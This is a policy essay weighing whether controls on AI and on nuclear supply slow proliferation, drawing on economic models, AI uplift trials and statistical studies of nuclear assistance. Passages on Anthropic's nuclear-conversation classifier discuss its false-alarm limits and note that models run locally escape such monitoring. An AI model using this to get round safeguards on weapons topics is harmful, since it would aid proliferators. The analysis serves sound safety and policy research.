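The cost of reproducing a capability that someone has already demonstrated tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor acquires the capability once it is worth the cost to them. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability than the authorities are prepared to allow, and someone has to monitor or stop the rest. The enforcement burden may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, which could weaken a control even if its rules stay the same.

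Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access, which raise the cost of acquisition, provide a limited window of time. Some arithmetic (not Sytsma's) illustrates why. Suppose the cost of a capability halves every year and a control makes it four times as expensive. An actor that would have bought it next year now has to wait for two more halvings, which take two years. Delaying the purchase by another two years would require quadrupling the cost again. If costs halve every seven months, the same control causes a delay of only fourteen months. The delay has the same form as the crossing time in the nuclear model, with the rate of progress in the denominator.

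The control has no effect on an actor that is willing to pay the higher price. If a capability costs $20 million and a government would pay $100 million for it, raising the cost to $80 million won't stop the purchase. Sytsma accordingly finds that such controls matter most for actors close to the point of adoption. This is a problem for nuclear policy, since a state determined to have a bomb may be willing to pay a great deal. A less committed state, or a small group within a government, might be closer to the point where a higher cost would change its decision.

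According to Sytsma, a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them, so no single trend is enough to defeat it. The regime can last longer if it invests in enforcement whose workload grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Checking each buyer individually scales poorly, because ten times as many buyers means roughly ten times as much work. Controlling a few suppliers of an essential machine should scale better, provided they remain few.

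Kembery (2024) made a related argument earlier, without the economics, in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. Existing AI governance rests on the assumption that powerful models need very large amounts of computing power, which makes them easy to locate. Kembery expected a shift towards smaller, decentralised and openly available models that people could train without detection and modify easily. Chip controls would then be a weaker obstacle, and authorities would find it harder to identify who had got past them.

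Sytsma advises governments to use the time they gain from restrictions to strengthen downstream safeguards, especially on the specific inputs that turn an AI capability into harm. These inputs may remain scarce and controllable after the models no longer are. For a nuclear weapon, the obvious ones are fissile material and the equipment to produce it. This advice is close to the calculation with the lower ceiling, and rather different from a general recommendation to restrict AI. A limit on chips or model weights would be temporary, and would be useful if governments tightened control of the physical inputs in the meantime.

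### When monitoring fails to deter

The RAND framework treats enforcement mainly as a growing burden. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, offers a theory of how enforcement affects the target's behaviour. The paper is about regulating companies, but targets that adapt are also a familiar problem in nuclear smuggling.

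In their inspection game, a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can stop, or pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because punishment is limited, three stable outcomes are possible. The firm may comply from the start, violate the rules until the regulator recognises the violation and then stop, or keep redesigning for ever.

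Better monitoring can make the firm stop when caught instead of redesigning endlessly, but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold. Below that threshold, better monitoring catches more violations and gives the regulator more work without reducing total harm, an effect Jin and colleagues call congestion.

In a made-up example, a firm earns $1 million a month from a violation, and redesigning the violation and paying the next fine costs $10 million. If the regulator takes 20 months on average to recognise each new version, redesign pays. If better software cuts this to 12 months, redesign still pays, so the firm continues and the regulator handles many more cases. The firm gives up only when recognition takes less than 10 months. If AI then lowers the combined cost of redesign and the fine to $6 million, the regulator has to recognise each version in under six months. Jin and colleagues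 find the same pattern in their full game, where the regulator has to meet a higher threshold to make the firm give up when the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper.

Human review can be another bottleneck. Suppose a customs office screens 100,000 orders, of which ten are illicit. Its software flags all ten, but also 1 per cent of the rest, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. If staff can examine only 200 alerts, chosen at random, they will find about two of the illicit orders. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would let them examine every alert and find all ten. A more sensitive detector wouldn't help, because the software already flags every illicit order. This is why Jin and colleagues argue that when review capacity is short, precision matters as much as the intensity of detection.

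The game describes a nuclear programme's purchasing better than its plants. If a front company is exposed, the purchasing agent can cheaply register another, so a modest increase in monitoring may only produce more front companies. A government whose secret enrichment plant is exposed loses an expensive installation and may face sanctions or military attack. Redesign in this case means moving the plant, which is very costly. By this logic, the threshold for deterring secret plants should be much lower than the threshold for deterring illicit orders.

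That also suggests a case for restriction that the nuclear model leaves out. When essential equipment is difficult to replace, it is harder to start again after detection, so deterrence requires less monitoring.

### The assumptions behind the results

In these theories, controls mostly delay the spread of technology, and the delay gets shorter as progress speeds up. The theories also suggest that spending a little more on restricting inputs or improving detection may achieve nothing until spending passes some threshold. The threshold is the bigger problem for a government deciding where to spend its next million dollars, because neither the nuclear model nor the inspection game shows where it lies for nuclear proliferation.

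Sytsma and the lower-ceiling calculation agree on physical inputs, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sytsma says only that downstream inputs *may* remain scarce. Allison and Herzog assume the ceiling and hold it fixed however good AI becomes. If AI helped engineers find a cheaper, more compact way to enrich uranium, the ceiling would rise, and a control designed around today's equipment would be much less useful.

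Combining everything that helps a proliferator in one score also hides which part is scarce. A weapons programme needs both knowledge and material, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. If material is the bottleneck, neither very rapid progress in AI nor restrictions on it would change P much. If expertise is the bottleneck, P could rise quickly and then stall when the programme runs short of material. The single curve can represent such a stall only through its ceiling, so the choice of 120 matters a great deal.

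Allison and Herzog also give detectors the same upgrades in all three growth cases, so faster AI progress makes P rise faster but never brings forward a detector upgrade. Slow public institutions may justify this assumption, but it accounts for much of the bad result in the fast case. If the detectors' score instead climbed from 50 towards the same ceiling of 120, at the same rate as P, detectors would never fall behind, and R(10) would be about 0.13, a third of the published figure.

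Unlike a control on centrifuge equipment, a control that slowed AI everywhere would also slow the software that analysts use to detect proliferation in satellite images and trade records. To help on balance, it would have to hold back proliferators more than inspectors, for example by denying chips to some countries while the IAEA and its main supporters kept access to the best models.

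## Experiments and tests on what AI adds

Restrictions on AI can slow a weapons programme only if AI gives the programme something it lacks. Researchers call this *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other resources alone. Measuring it requires a comparison group, because a model's alarming answer may only repeat what a search engine would have found. Most of the careful comparisons so far concern biology, and only one published trial appears to have a nuclear part.

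### Novices in a real laboratory

Written tests had already given cause for concern by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such ability helps beginners do laboratory work.

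In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five biology tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure for producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

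| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. But only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of success rates with AI to those without runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

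The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. AI users successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, added afterwards, estimated the gain on a typical task at 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably gave novices at most a small advantage on this kind of work.

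The biology trial is only a partial guide to nuclear work. It supplied equipment and materials, which are the hardest things for a nuclear programme to get, and participants could retry as often as they liked. A shortage of material makes AI less useful to a nuclear programme. But the trial also tested beginners working alone for two months, whereas a government building an enrichment plant can employ trained engineers for years, and they may be able to get more out of AI.

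### Tests without a laboratory

Results are quite different when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

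Both studies used models from the same period, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the AI. Someone who answers questions correctly on a screen may still be unable to do the laboratory work, though AI that fails to help with that work could still be useful for design or analysis. A nuclear programme needs both design and hands-on work. If the biology results apply to nuclear work, AI would help with simulation and design well before it made much difference to running a plant.

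Other trials have been too small to support firm conclusions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience. The AI group did better, but with five people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the newest trial, described in the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices wrote plans with the help of either Reflection's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because a small trial can miss a real effect and a comparison between two models doesn't show how people would do without either. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

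Nearly all these studies recruit novices, but the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trained people have at least tried to misuse these systems. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

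### The trial with a nuclear arm

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans, 135 of them in the nuclear arm. One group had only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and revised the plan with it the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

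To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. The nuclear plans did not meet this test. Experts rated 26 per cent of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction, but technical reviewers put the average chance of success at 8 per cent and operational reviewers at 14 per cent. Both figures are below the study's threshold of 17 per cent, which is based on only 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of nuclear material.

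Only the radiological arm, which concerned exposing people to radiation without a nuclear explosion, showed material uplift. Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The nuclear result is reassuring about a narrow question. With about 45 people in each group and a strict rule, the study could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the participants planned how to acquire fissile material and move it across a border. They did not design a weapon or work out how to produce the material, and nobody carried out a plan.

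The study also excluded anyone who had completed more than two courses in nuclear science. Gupta and colleagues reason that experts already have the knowledge, so the important question is whether a model could turn people without it into new threats. That makes sense for terrorism and smuggling, but it leaves out the government programmes that Allison and Herzog modelled, which would start with trained staff and might still benefit from working faster.

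### The nuclear classifier and its critics

Government laboratories can test things that outside researchers cannot, because they know which information is secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that disclosed no secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, which it announced on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

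Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons-related prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. Even with no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 4 per cent. Since nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, even a 1 per cent rate could produce so many false alarms that the genuine cases would be hard to find, as in the customs example.

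The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. People were asking about nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

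These figures measure how well the classifier recognises a worrying conversation, not whether Claude's answers would help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic's announcement gives no findings from the NNSA's year of testing.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, considers the exercise security theatre. In *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025, *Wired*), Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. By the same reasoning, testers learn little from finding no secrets in a model that never had access to them.

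One reply is that useful help need not involve secrets. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) cites OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4, which identified a key risk in the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. Such help could save a programme time even if every fact was already public.

Another argument, made by Allison and Herzog, is that models can work out things that nobody taught them. It has become much stronger since they wrote. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Khlaaf's objection is still persuasive where a designer needs measurements from secret experiments, since reasoning alone cannot supply them. It is weaker for calculation, engineering and troubleshooting, which make up much of the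 work.

The classifier also works only on conversations that pass through Anthropic's systems. Pan and Cheng point out that nobody can monitor a model running on a user's own computer, which is a problem for any safeguard of this type.

### Developers' weapons thresholds

AI companies also set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

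In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, citing weaknesses that limit its ability to stand in for scarce experts. In November, Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The company offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and lets vetted organisations apply for Mythos.

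A CB-1 rating doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because the rated models are about a year newer and the rating is a judgement based on many tests rather than a measured success rate. Comparisons over time are also difficult because the thresholds change. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the threshold for novel weapons.

The summaries of the Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 system cards give no equivalent level for nuclear weapons. Secrecy is one likely reason. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, explains that companies without access to sensitive nuclear information struggle to design effective tests or set meaningful thresholds.

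### Material as the bottleneck

The Frontier Model Forum gives another reason to treat nuclear weapons differently. It considers the main bottleneck for a malicious actor to be access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. It therefore suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do.

Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, similarly conclude that a modern weapon is probably beyond a non-state group. Such a group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public, so the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. The experts they consulted worried most that AI could combine scattered public documents to reveal weaknesses in a site's security. Some doubted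 that the newest models add much here, because older software can also sift large amounts of data.

The two publications should not count as independent confirmation because both draw on the same series of workshops. The Frontier Model Forum funded those workshops, and its member companies benefit if governments focus on guarding material instead of restricting models. The conclusion is still plausible, since the Nuclear Threat Initiative's interview study had similar findings.

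It applies less well to states. A group without a country has to steal or buy fissile material, while a government can try to make its own. Making it is an engineering problem, and knowledge is part of what the government lacks.

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs* (Stewart, 2024), written at the Middlebury Institute, divides that problem into five ways a language model might assist weapons production, each of which researchers could test: suggesting production processes, giving technical assistance, writing code for simulations, helping design parts and possibly connecting users to manufacturing services. The framework lists these possibilities but does not measure them. No published trial appears to have tested any of the five on nuclear production; Gupta and colleagues' nuclear arm dealt with acquiring and transporting material.

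Models have also become much better at some of these tasks since 2024. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three electronic devices from scratch. The devices worked, though ordinary electronics are very different from enrichment equipment.

### Can AI replace tacit knowledge?

How much all this would help a government depends largely on whether AI can substitute for tacit knowledge, as Allison and Herzog expect, or states will struggle to absorb the technology, as Montgomery expects.

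In the laboratory trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone demonstrate a technique may teach it better than text can. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them.

Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But more than half the participants without AI managed it, and the AI group did somewhat better. Tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier on this task than the experts had assumed.

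The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. These were some of their clearest failures, and they involved knowledge that people can write down. Better models can correct such mistakes even if the problem of tacit knowledge remains unsolved, so the trial may understate what later models can do.

None of this tests Montgomery's claim directly, because the claim is about organisations. A state programme has to coordinate suppliers, managers and engineers in secret, and one person's success at a lab bench doesn't show how well AI helps with that. A better experiment would give teams of trained engineers several months to build and run a harmless but demanding machine, some with current AI and some without.

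### How quickly the results age

A finding of no uplift usually goes out of date sooner than a finding of uplift. If one model helps people substantially, its successors probably will too, unless developers add effective safeguards. A finding of no uplift applies only to the models that participants used and their skill at using them.

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later. If the latest measured pace has held, the length of software task that models can handle has since doubled more than four times. Skill at handling cells or machinery has presumably not improved as fast, but the trial is already weak evidence about the advice that current models give.

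Results also changed between earlier trials. In their survey of previous work, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 RAND trial that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans and a 2025 Anthropic trial that found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The trials had different designs, and Anthropic's had only eight to ten people per group, so better models may explain only part of the change.

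The judgement about fissile material should last longer, because a better language model does not by itself give a group any material. That judgement would need revision if AI made material much easier to produce or steal.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts that tests of this kind would predict a sudden jump in ability. This is a serious problem for a government that wants proof of nuclear uplift before it restricts AI. A large trial can take most of a year to run and publish, and in the fast case of the Allison–Herzog model, efforts to slow the growth of enabling technology achieve nothing if they begin after two years.

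## Statistical studies of nuclear supply

Trials of AI assistance have not covered the production of fissile material, but governments have helped each other with it since the 1950s. Political scientists have used this record to study whether countries that received nuclear help became more likely to build weapons. If they did, withholding help might make countries less likely to build them. This inference is indirect because the researchers count the help countries received and have no record of the requests suppliers refused.

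Most of these studies use *country-years*, with one row of data for each country in each year. Each row records whether the country had received help, how rich and industrialised it was, whether it had a serious enemy, and whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a weapon. Researchers then estimate how much the yearly chance of starting a programme or acquiring a weapon differs between countries with and without help, after adjusting for the other factors.

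### Plants, material and weapon designs

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied *sensitive nuclear assistance*, the most dangerous kind of help. A country received such assistance if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Help with research and power reactors does not count. Kroenig identified twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. Nine countries acquired weapons in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

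Kroenig expects nuclear assistance to reduce a country's design work, its costs and the time it spends under foreign pressure. Suppliers can also pass on tacit knowledge. For example, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully working.

The main estimate comes from a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long it takes for something to happen. The *hazard* is the chance, at a given time, that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them:

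hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b × help + effects of the other factors)

Here "help" is 1 for recipients and 0 for everyone else. Kroenig estimated b at 2.093, so recipients had about eight times the hazard of otherwise similar countries (e^2.093 ≈ 8.1, which the article reports as an increase of 711 per cent). The published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.3 to 28 times. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the hazard ratio was 4.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 17.

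Nine acquisitions in roughly 5,900 country-years is an average chance of about 0.15 per cent a year, so an eightfold increase would bring it to only around 1 per cent. Domestic industry made a larger difference than foreign help. Countries above a basic threshold of steel and electricity production had about 31 times the hazard of those below it.

The result depends on very few countries. It remains statistically significant if any one of China, Israel and Pakistan is left out, but according to a footnote, leaving out any two makes it insignificant. The yes-or-no measure of help is also crude. Kroenig says Egypt failed to build a weapon because suppliers kept refusing to help, but the data list Egypt as a recipient of French reprocessing help in 1980.

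Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010), in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, added the composite index of national capability to Kroenig's model. The index is a broader measure of state capacity that combines a country's population, industry and military resources. With the index included, assistance had little effect on the probability of acquiring weapons. Kroenig had tested the original model by removing control variables one at a time, which could not show the effect of a variable the model had left out. However, assistance had remained statistically significant when Kroenig added it to two earlier models by other researchers.

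With only nine acquisitions, adding one control variable can easily change the result. China's size might be enough to predict that it would get a weapon, and if the index explains China's acquisition, the estimated effect of help rests on Israel and Pakistan. The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to distrust the figure of eight, but it doesn't establish that help made no difference.

### Civilian cooperation

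Most nuclear trade is for electricity, medicine and research. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

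The IAEA provides technical help as well as inspections. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) cites a similar finding by Brown and Kaplow (2014) that states were more likely to seek or acquire weapons if they had received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing.

If both findings are right, governments that want to prevent proliferation should restrict far more than enrichment plants. But in all of Kroenig's models, countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the effect was statistically significant only in some. Kroenig suggests that the bargain in the NPT may be working, with countries giving up the weapons option in return for civilian technology. Kroenig and three other scholars also responded to Fuhrmann in a published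 exchange, *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

Part of the disagreement may come from what each researcher counts. An agreement is a promise to cooperate, and Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The number of agreements therefore partly measures a government's interest in nuclear technology, which could be a cause of both the agreements and its weapons programme.

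### Power reactors

Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries that build power reactors are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In the table, an energy programme means a power reactor operating or under construction, except in the first row, which counts only operating reactors.

| Comparison | With energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, operating reactors only | 0.17% | 0.25% |
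| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Acquired weapons, among states that sought them | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years under US nuclear sanctions, among states seeking weapons | 29% | 8.9% |

The figures on starting a programme cover 1954 to 2000. If reactors under construction count, countries with an energy programme were about two and a half times as likely to start one. But this ratio is based on only four starts in 780 country-years with an energy programme and eleven in 5,418 without one. Its rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 8, even before adjusting for other factors.

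Rich industrial countries are more likely to build reactors and better able to build weapons. When Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only 1.4 times as high for countries with an energy programme as for those without, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The estimated effect was negative in seven of the nine versions of the test Miller ran, and it was not clearly different from zero in any of them.

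These results also depend heavily on individual cases. Before the adjustment for wealth and industry, the effect was close to significance (p = 0.09), but leaving out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, raised the p-value to 0.26. The acquisition figures depend on how North Korea is classified, since it is debatable whether it had an energy programme. Moving it to the other group changes the success rates from 44 and 37.5 per cent to 50 and 28.5 per cent.

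Miller acknowledges that tests with so few cases have limited power. They suggest that energy programmes are unlikely to have a strong effect, but they can't rule out a modest one.

This is compatible with Kroenig's result, because a power reactor does not give a country the means to separate plutonium or enrich uranium. Miller also chose not to adjust for sensitive assistance, since an energy programme might be a way of getting it. If both researchers are right, suppliers should worry most about enrichment and reprocessing and much less about ordinary power stations.

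### What supply can do for detection

Miller argues that an energy programme makes weapons technically easier to build but also brings more scrutiny and gives the country more to lose. Foreign suppliers visit the sites, intelligence agencies know which sites and scientists to watch, and most reactors are under safeguards. A country that depends on imported fuel also has more reason to fear losing its supply.

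The intelligence figures support this only in part. They come from 60 declassified US assessments of 15 countries, and governments do not declassify at random. American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme when the country also had an energy programme, but much more likely to overestimate it. They were right about 37 per cent of the time with an energy programme and 33 per cent without one, calculated from the percentages in the table. An energy programme seems to have drawn attention to the country without making analysts' judgements much more accurate. That attention may still have helped to stop weapons programmes, but it came with more false alarms.

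Conditional supply can also bring inspectors into a country. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) responds to the studies that link nuclear help to proliferation by examining how governments decided to join non-proliferation agreements. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers made joining such agreements a condition of nuclear help, and Gibbons concludes that the offer of help persuaded states to join, most importantly the NPT. Membership brings safeguards and gives states more to lose if they later decide to seek weapons.

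*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* makes a theoretical argument for the same trade-off. In its model, nuclear assistance brings a country closer to a weapon but also shows the donor how competent the country's scientists are. The donor can use that information to judge what else to offer in exchange for restraint. In some cases the information is worth more to the donor than the bargaining position it gives up by helping, though the help can still lead to proliferation.

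Restriction can therefore affect detection, although the Allison–Herzog model treats them as separate choices. A supplier that refuses all nuclear trade may lose inspectors, contacts and the ability to threaten to cut off supply later. It keeps most of these benefits if it sells a reactor under safeguards but withholds enrichment and reprocessing technology.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

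A hypothetical example shows how far these comparisons can mislead. Suppose ten out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and five of those ten will succeed whether or not anyone helps them. Eight of the ten ask for help and get it. Four of those eight succeed, as does one of the two that get no help. Twelve other countries also get help, but they only want electricity.

A researcher who cannot tell which countries want weapons will find that four of the 20 countries with help succeeded (20 per cent), compared with one of the 80 without it (1.25 per cent). Help appears to multiply the risk by 16, although it had no effect. If a historian then discovers that one of the four successful recipients never got help, the ratio falls to about 6.

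Controls create the opposite illusion. Suppose that suppliers correctly suspect eight of the ten countries and apply strict export controls only to them. The controls halve a country's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent, so two of the eight succeed instead of four. One of the two unsuspected countries also succeeds. The success rate is then 25 per cent under controls and about 1 per cent everywhere else. Controls appear to make a country 23 times as likely to obtain weapons, even though they stopped two countries from doing so.

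Both kinds of selection occur in practice. In Kroenig's data, states in a lasting rivalry account for 76 per cent of the country-years with sensitive help and 27 per cent of those without it. In separate work, Kroenig found that suppliers are more likely to help a state that shares an enemy with them, and that enemy also gives the recipient a reason to want a weapon. As for controls, Miller reports that the United States tried in the 1970s to stop or limit sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and succeeded at least partly each time. Four of those five countries still appear among Kroenig's recipients, so a country can count as helped even though suppliers refused it part of what it wanted.

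Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar countries. Kroenig matched recipients with non-recipients that had similar wealth, rivalries, alliances, political systems and trade. In the matched sample, the hazard was almost thirteen times as high for recipients. But researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that wants a nuclear weapon usually hides that intention.

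Studies of the NPT have the same difficulty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that some countries joined because they never wanted weapons. Others joined reluctantly, under pressure, and were then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In others, new leaders with nuclear ambitions inherited their predecessors' commitment. These countries all look the same in the data, although the treaty changed the course of only some of them.

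Of 13 statistical studies listed in the essay, six found that membership went with less proliferation and seven found mixed or insignificant results. CSIS regards Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) as the best attempt so far. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members and non-members with similar chances of ratifying. The estimated yearly probability of pursuing weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. (These are much higher than Miller's percentages, which cover all countries and count only the year in which a programme starts.)

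Only a quite strong unobserved factor could reverse that result, so it is fairly good evidence that the treaty helped. CSIS nevertheless thinks the treaty's effect may be fundamentally unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could isolate it, because membership wasn't randomly assigned. Even if we knew the effect, we would learn little about restriction on its own, because membership combines inspections, access to civilian technology and a public promise, and the data don't show which of these mattered.

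### Do controls change trade?

Other studies test whether controls change what countries buy and sell, without trying to explain weapons programmes. There are fewer of these, and many concern costs or diplomacy. Jones and Karreth (2010), in a study for the US State Department, examined the complaint that controls on dual-use goods hold back growth and trade, including in importing countries. Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, considered whether US sanctions against one country lead others to change their own dual-use trade. Other governments learn from sanctions what Washington wants and see its leverage, so they may adjust before anyone threatens them.

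Total trade is a poor measure of whether a control has stopped a weapons programme. If a country imports 10,000 pressure gauges a year and a secret programme needs 200 of them, a control that blocked only those 200 would reduce imports by 2 per cent, which is easy to miss among ordinary yearly changes. A large fall in trade could mean that the control had blocked mostly harmless buyers, or that the programme now bought its gauges elsewhere. Customs statistics make a control's effect even harder to measure because their categories usually mix controlled and uncontrolled goods.

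### From help received to help refused

The evidence is strongest for restricting only enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, weapons-grade material and weapon designs, but even there it is suggestive at best. Kroenig's estimate rests on three countries and did not hold when Bowen and colleagues added a control variable. The case for restricting ordinary reactors is weaker, because Fuhrmann's results conflict with Miller's and Kroenig's.

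If the eightfold ratio were entirely due to sensitive assistance, about seven-eighths of the recipients' hazard would come from that assistance, and a complete ban on it would have prevented or delayed two or three of the nine acquisitions up to 2000. The ban would have been worthwhile, but it would not have affected the six states for which Kroenig records no sensitive assistance.

It is also unclear whether a refused country would give up, find another supplier or build the plant itself. Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* summarises an argument by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro that demand for nuclear weapons would persist if supply shrank, so reducing foreign help might only make weapons more expensive. The higher cost could still deter some governments and delay others. Most of the transfers in Kroenig's data were decisions by governments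 to help a partner, so they are much better evidence about whether suppliers should show restraint than about whether a licensing office can stop a front company from buying parts.

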